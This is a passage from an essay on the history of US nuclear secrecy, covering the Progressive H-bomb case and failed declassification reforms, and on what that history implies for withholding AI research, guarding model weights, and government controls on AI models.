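Many less famous people also came under suspicion. Roebke reports that the FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in under two years, and that the checks extended to laboratory staff who did no secret work and to students with federal grants.

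### Private research on laser fusion

The Restricted Data category covered private research as well as government work. This caused trouble in the early 1970s, when a small Michigan company announced that it would use lasers to produce clean fusion energy and wanted to patent and sell the technology. According to Wellerstein, the Atomic Energy Commission objected that the technology was neither new nor private. Its weapons laboratories had been working on laser fusion in secret for nearly a decade, and some of the physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb. The government could therefore classify the company's research without having funded it.

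Both sides had a case, because the company was doing civilian energy research with private money, but publishing its results might have exposed weapons secrets. A business in this position can't know in advance how much of its work it will be able to patent, publish or discuss with investors. It is less clear that secrecy deprived the public of a source of energy, since the government declassified most of the field in the late 1990s and no power station was running on laser fusion a quarter-century later.

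### Phillips, Morland and *The Progressive*

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, became a national celebrity in 1976 for drawing up a bomb design. TIME reported that the government had classified his paper, even though all its sources were public. People could reasonably infer from the classification that the design was good. By then officials and their critics were arguing over how easily a terrorist could make a crude bomb. If most of the necessary information was in public libraries, guarding uranium and plutonium made more sense than guarding information.

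The government made the same mistake on a larger scale three years later. *The Progressive*, a magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, opposed the arms race. Its managing editor, Sam Day, believed that the mystique of the hydrogen bomb kept the public out of decisions about it. In 1978 the magazine asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force officer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to investigate government secrecy. He spent six months reading encyclopaedias and congressional records, visiting weapons factories and museums, and interviewing officials and scientists, and put together an account of how the bomb worked.

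Day sent drafts to outside reviewers. One reviewer, a graduate student, passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, then gave the draft to the Department of Energy, which had taken over responsibility for nuclear secrets. The editors also sent the article to the department and asked it to check the facts. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that at a meeting on 2 March 1979 the editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could have reached such an important secret. The department offered to rewrite the sensitive passages, but the magazine refused, and the government went to court.

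The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that public facts could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", if the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. It makes some sense, because finding the few relevant facts among thousands takes skill, and someone who reads the finished article doesn't have to search for them. But the theory is almost impossible to disprove. A writer who shows that every fact came from a library has answered only part of the charge, and the government can say that explaining the rest would reveal the secret.

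On 26 March the judge, Robert Warren, issued a prior restraint, an injunction that stops publication in advance. He believed it was the first of its kind in American history. In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, said in a sworn statement for the government that Morland's main concepts were not in the public literature. A physicist supporting the magazine cited that 1950 article as evidence that much of the material was already public.

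The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, researchers found that officials had mistakenly declassified a revealing weapons report from 1956. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources, described his conclusions in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter and obtained an order against a student newspaper at Berkeley, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then dropped its case. Shortly before the end, a Justice Department lawyer had admitted that "nobody could know, what was out there". On 1 October, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Because no higher court had ruled, the "born secret" reading of the law survived.

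The government's lawsuit also told the world that Morland was broadly right. DeVolpi and three other physicists had reviewed his draft and later gave evidence against the injunction. They could see that his account was plausible, but they couldn't tell how closely it matched a real weapon until government witnesses said in public affidavits that it was essentially correct. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces a statement from the case that linked lines in the article to the idea behind the first successful hydrogen bombs. When the four physicists wrote to another senator to complain about this breach of security, the department classified their letter too.

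If officials had kept to their usual policy of "no comment", the article would have appeared that spring as one amateur's theory. Instead it became the standard public account of the weapon, and Wellerstein attributes this partly to the government's apparent endorsement. But DeVolpi and colleagues noted that the article contained none of the measurements needed to build the weapon, and that a country starting from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

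### Reforms that did not last

Officials had been trying to limit nuclear secrecy since the end of the war. Three months after Hiroshima, General Groves set up a declassification committee under Richard Tolman. Its members included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Its reports became the basis of postwar policy, and its guide made releasing information routine. But the people who wrote the rules had helped run the bomb project, and outsiders could not easily question their choices. Hunt notes in the roundtable that the committee's first report was classified.

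Lilienthal wanted the new Atomic Energy Commission to go further, but even a modest attempt to explain its policy could become absurd. One Commission statement from 1947 began, "The areas in which we can make no comment are as follows". The Soviet bomb test, Fuchs's arrest and the leaks about the hydrogen bomb then made any proposal for more declassification look reckless, although official declassification had caused none of them. The Commission also had few allies in Washington, and Wellerstein argues that it could act independently only when the president supported it.

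Declassification went much faster once it served the government's aims. As part of Atoms for Peace, the Commission released enough research for a 1955 conference in Geneva to fill sixteen volumes, and a second conference in 1958 produced thirty-three more. This went well beyond what the postwar reformers had imagined, and much of it happened under Strauss, who favoured tight control. Officials now had a reason to publish and a president who would defend them. Lilienthal had argued that openness would benefit science and democracy, which gave agencies little reason to take a risk.

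Hazel O'Leary had a better opportunity to reduce secrecy in the 1990s because the Cold War was over and activists were pressing for disclosure. Her department renamed its Office of Classification the Office of Declassification. The government revealed that it had conducted about a fifth of its nuclear tests without announcing them, and that researchers in the 1940s had carried out radiation experiments on patients without informed consent. It had therefore used secrecy to hide wrongdoing as well as weapons designs. But Congress soon began investigating allegations of Chinese espionage, and officials became cautious again, citing the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In a passage that Wilson quotes, Wellerstein finds it most striking "that so little has changed" since the Cold War. The facts O'Leary released remained public, but her successors did not have to release more.

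### Why officials prefer to withhold

An official who releases a dangerous fact may lose a job or go to prison, while outsiders usually never find out when a harmless one is withheld. The Atomic Energy Act punishes wrongful disclosure but sets no matching penalty for needless secrecy. In the roundtable, Wellerstein says that many of the censors he studied shared their critics' doubts but feared being punished or seeing someone stricter take over their agency. The threat was not equally serious for everyone. Wheeler kept his career after losing the hydrogen bomb pages, but few document reviewers are as hard to replace as he was.

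The rules also leave reviewers little choice. In 2015 the Department of Energy told Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb with Wheeler, to cut about a tenth of his memoir. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford with his sources, saw nothing in the book that looked secret. Some of the disputed material had been in a well-known history for twenty years. But the department's reviewer had to follow the official guide, which still listed it as secret. Ford published the book uncut, and *The New York Times* ran a story about the dispute. An official could have avoided the embarrassment by changing the guide, but would then have been held responsible for any information the change released.

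Taxpayers and researchers bear most of the burden of this caution. Roebke reports that the government spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification and produces about three times as many classified records as unclassified ones. These figures cover all official secrets, not just nuclear ones.

Defenders of secrecy answer that its successes are invisible. If a government gives up on a bomb because it cannot solve a technical problem, American officials may never hear of it, while any foolish deletion can end up in a newspaper. Judge Warren also pointed to a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced a magazine, a later court could correct the error, but if he wrongly allowed publication, he might help to cause a nuclear war that nobody could undo. On this view, secrecy that was usually needless could still be justified if it prevented a single catastrophe.

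This is a serious argument for protecting information that would clearly help someone build a weapon. It is a much weaker defence of the whole system, because almost any nuclear fact has some small chance of helping an enemy. Secrecy can also contribute to irreversible disasters. War planners who hide their assumptions from critics may make a nuclear war more likely or more destructive, and declassifying the radiation experiments later could not restore the patients' health. Warren weighed possible deaths against a delay to a magazine article, but in nuclear policy lives can depend on what officials conceal as well as on what they release.

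## What does this history say about keeping AI research and models secret?

Wellerstein has lectured several times on what nuclear history can teach people who want to control other technologies. In February 2017 he spoke on "Secrecy and the Control of Science and Technology" at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, including AI. He spoke about governing science to a National Academies panel in 2019, and about "Controlling Sensitive Technology" in 2023 to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. His CV gives only the titles of these three talks, and none mentions AI. *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, the abstract of another 2019 talk, offered physicists lessons for controlling information about "emerging technologies that may pose novel existential risks", but did not name the technologies.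 None of this states a view on AI secrecy, and people who apply his history to AI are drawing their own conclusions.

Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to make a technology work. He has not studied chemistry since high school, so if someone gave him instructions for converting plutonium from one form to another, he would probably die trying to follow them. He said a computer virus is different because its written code is "the final technology". A trained AI model is also a file that works when someone runs it, though Wellerstein was not talking about AI. An idea for building a better model is more like the plutonium instructions, since whoever learns it still needs engineers, data and many chips. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to keeping AI research secret than to protecting finished models.

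### Withholding research

Some AI safety researchers practise nondisclosure by default, publishing only what they have specifically decided to release. In 2018, MIRI adopted this policy for much of its research. Supporters of the policy worry about information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. A discovery about how AI systems learn might help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a published insight may be used more to advance capabilities than to improve safety.

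The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, gives qualified support to this worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argues that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten a race between developers, and that the winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay. But he thinks openness about safety measures and developers' goals is plausibly good, both for people alive now and for future generations. If he is right, withholding everything by default will hold back some of the work most worth sharing.

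Staying silent at least leaves open the option of publishing later. In the 1950s the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* kept quiet about the hydrogen bomb, even though it campaigned against secrecy. Wellerstein does not think its editors were hypocrites, because they also wanted to avoid encouraging the arms race and could not take back an article once they had published it.

How long a withheld result stays secret depends heavily on how many others are looking for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each rival group finds the result at a constant rate of 10 per cent a year, that the groups work independently, and that the first to find it publishes. Ten groups have a combined rate of 10 × 0.1 = 1 discovery a year, so the result stays secret for one year on average. Two groups have a combined rate of 0.2, so it stays secret for five years on average, but there is still an 18 per cent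 chance that one of them will publish within the first year.

How long a result stays secret depends on how many groups would publish it. If nine of the ten rivals would also keep the result to themselves, the average wait for publication rises to ten years. Szilard's first campaign failed because a single laboratory in Paris was unwilling to withhold its results. A few like-minded safety groups can agree not to publish, but they will gain little if dozens of university and company teams are working on the same problem and plan to publish. The wait can also get shorter when more people join the field or someone hints that there is something to find.

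Critics within the safety community make a different complaint, that secrecy stops researchers from learning when they are wrong. Someone who shows an idea to only three trusted colleagues hears few objections and can easily overrate how new or dangerous it is. Szilard had this problem in the mid-1930s, before anyone had discovered fission. He applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction and asked the government to keep it secret, hoping officials would fund research. Wellerstein told Grace that the patent relied on a kind of reaction that nobody knew to exist, and that it mixed "the germ of a good idea" with many bad ones. Szilard could not yet tell which parts were worth hiding. His years of work on the problem prepared him to see what fission meant, but he learned of fission because other people had announced it.

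People inside a secrecy system are also bad at judging what outsiders know. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that they often cannot tell a real secret from something that is officially secret but on Wikipedia. He added that the rituals of secrecy make members feel specially chosen, and more in control than they are. He was describing government, but a small research group that trusts its own judgement could easily make the same mistakes.

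The long-term effects of secrecy are harder to judge. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy gradually corrupts the institutions that rely on it, because outsiders cannot correct their errors. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a forum post about his essay, takes the argument seriously but grants that secrecy has an obvious advantage in a contest, since a rival cannot see the details of a technology without a leak, a spy or a captured machine. Defenders of secrecy reply that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, has worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. It probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before academics published it. The NSA's record is a fair answer to the claim that secrecy always ruins an organisation, but the agency has a large staff with security clearances who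 can check one another's work, and a small safety institute does not.

Nondisclosure makes the most sense for a result that few others are close to finding and that would clearly help capabilities more than safety. For everything else, reviewing papers one at a time, as Gregory Breit's wartime committee did, is a better model than withholding them by default.

### Guarding model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Like enriched uranium, and unlike an idea, weights take an industrial effort to make. Even a rival who fully understands the method still needs the chips and electricity. Wellerstein's preference for controlling materials over facts might therefore seem to support guarding weights, although he has not drawn that conclusion.

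The case for guarding model weights is strong. A company can keep the weights on a few well-protected systems and let millions of customers use the model without giving them a copy. The public loses much less this way than if the company hid the model entirely. Stolen weights would also give a thief more than Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, which still had to make its own plutonium. The thief would need computers to run the weights but could skip the training that produced them.

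Uranium is easier to guard in other ways. Staff who weigh a plant's uranium may notice when some goes missing, and a stolen kilogram supplies only part of a bomb. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not find out until someone else is running its model. The thief can also make any number of further copies. Security staff therefore have to stop the first theft, even if the thief is a trusted employee, as Fuchs was.

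The larger difficulty is that some capable developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that a month later it led all open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best closed models are still ahead, but only by months. An American company that locks up its weights can protect that lead and deny a thief whatever its newest model does better, but it can't restrict abilities that people can already download.

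A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its owner can give the software's maintainers access first, so they can repair the flaws before attackers have a comparable model. But the lead helps only if someone uses the time, and it ends when a similar open model appears.

Developers of open models can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous version's 33. This is probably because a model that is good at programming can work out many attacks for itself, much as Howard Morland worked out the hydrogen bomb from public facts. Withholding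 information becomes less effective as people or models get better at inferring it from what is still available.

### Classifying AI research

In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI companies, recorded a podcast about why they supported Donald Trump for president. They said they had warned the Biden White House that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, whose account Fortune (2024) reports, officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets in the nuclear era, that the "research vanished", and that it could do the same to any mathematics that led in a bad direction. Andreessen called this answer "verbatim" and worried that officials might classify linear algebra. Months later he repeated the story to the journalist Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc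 Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

Horowitz remembers a narrower remark. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalls telling an official that restricting AI models would amount to outlawing mathematics. The official replied that the government could do that, had done it "in the '40s around nuclear physics", and still kept some of the results classified. This version could be a boast about legal power, while Andreessen's is closer to a threat. Neither man names the official, though Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them listing the people they met, who included the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary. Andreessen also thought after the meetings that the administration wanted to control AI through a few companies. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc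 Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that the head of OpenAI rejected his account. Two people recall the remark, so something like it was probably made, but they are business partners who had reason to make the administration sound alarming.

Andreessen's remark is about half right as history. Congress did claim a whole field of knowledge, but nuclear physics did not vanish. The government released a great deal of reactor research in the 1950s and mainly withheld weapon designs and ways of producing bomb material. Laser fusion comes closest to his description, but even that research continued inside the weapons laboratories.

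Horowitz wonders whether the government hid a discovery that would have helped with today's problems in fundamental physics, though he admits he does not know what it classified. For such a discovery to have stayed hidden, physicists in other countries, who are not bound by American law, would have had to miss it for about eighty years.

Nobody could make linear algebra secret, since it is in every university library. A government could more plausibly try to hide new training methods that only a few companies know. American officials normally classify only information that the government owns or controls, and the Restricted Data category covers only nuclear subjects. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover private AI research in general.

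Unlike voluntary silence, such a law would bind every laboratory in the country, so no single researcher could decide to publish. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the most charitable argument for nuclear secrecy is that, even if it doesn't stop a country from getting the bomb, it may add time and expense and so give diplomats longer to work. He doesn't think that is "a crazy argument", though he says the evidence for it is hard to establish. The argument applies to AI only if foreign developers depend on American discoveries and somebody has a diplomatic plan for the extra time.

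Vannevar Bush described the main drawback of secrecy to President Truman in 1945. The United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia, he wrote, without also keeping them from most American scientists. In AI, those scientists would include many who look for dangerous flaws in models. Moonshot and other foreign companies could still publish.

### Models that are "born secret"

Existing law may already cover nuclear information produced by AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. They base this argument on the *Progressive* case.

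Zhang and Henderson distinguish between two ways of releasing a model. If a company keeps the weights private and filters what the model tells users, perhaps only a forbidden answer would be secret. If the company publishes the weights and people can extract weapon information from them, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there. The company might break the law by releasing the model, and could not undo the release.

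The law also applies only if the person who passes on Restricted Data intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren more or less assumed this requirement was met once he had found the article dangerous. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people make weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings to show what the companies knew. That would be unfortunate, because it would punish companies for being candid about risks.

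They think there is a "high chance" that developers would be liable, which seems too confident. As they acknowledge, Warren's ruling does not bind other courts. A judge might also hesitate to treat a whole general-purpose model as an illegal document because of one thing it can produce. But the government would not need to win a final judgment to delay a release. The attorney general can ask for an injunction against anyone about to break the Atomic Energy Act, and a six-month delay would be long in AI.

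A developer that wanted to comply would have to know which answers are secret, but the official guides that list them are partly secret. If officials helped the developer build a filter, users might learn something from what it blocked. A model that discussed nine wrong designs and refused to discuss the tenth would give the same kind of hint that the government gave when it sued *The Progressive*. A filter that blocked the whole subject would avoid this, but would also block many harmless questions.

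Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give small developers a regular way to have their models tested, since private conversations with officials work only for a few large companies. They end by questioning whether controlling information is the right approach. If ordinary people can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, it may be better to concentrate on later steps in making a bomb, such as obtaining uranium or plutonium. Most of the nuclear record supports this approach for bombs, but it is less useful against cyberattacks, which require no rare material.

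### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has since restricted advanced models without classifying any mathematics. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for officials to examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and had said that this was not a licensing requirement. Lawfare reasonably concludes that companies now face something like a licensing system in practice.

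Export controls treated the models more like centrifuges than like secrets, by restricting who could use a product. Officials could reverse the decision in under three weeks because Anthropic still held the only authorised copies. They could not have recalled an open-weight model. Nuclear history partly supports this approach, since Wellerstein thinks export controls did more than secrecy to slow the spread of the bomb. But officials also kept some of the old habits of secrecy. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the June order was justified.

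### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are not asking for secrecy. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the UN secretary-general proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, and Sam Altman suggested one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Others want to copy the Manhattan Project itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes a congressional commission that called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wellerstein's 2013 article "We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project" appeared years before the present argument about AI.

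The government paid for the wartime bomb project and could tell its contractors what to keep secret, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Classification would be harder for AI because these companies would resist an order to hide products they want to sell. Guarding model weights is easier because the companies already have commercial reasons to do it. But their secrecy could last longer than the government's, because the Freedom of Information Act, which helped Wellerstein research his history, does not apply to private companies.

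AI also has far more ordinary uses than a bomb design. The government could hide how a hydrogen bomb works without much harm to industry, but a model that might help an attacker also writes software and answers students' questions. This is a reason to restrict particular answers or check who is asking, rather than hide whole models. It also makes the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge harder to draw than it was for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose own boundaries never lasted long.

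Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of AI companies, who can make enormous decisions almost alone. She stresses that the harm occurs differently, because a company that releases a model does not attack anyone. The harm comes later, if users turn the model to malicious ends. She cites two other writers who find nothing in the nuclear world that resembles releasing such a capability to the public. She still thinks the comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Secrecy would make that problem worse, because the people deciding whether to release a model would also control most of the evidence others could use to challenge them.
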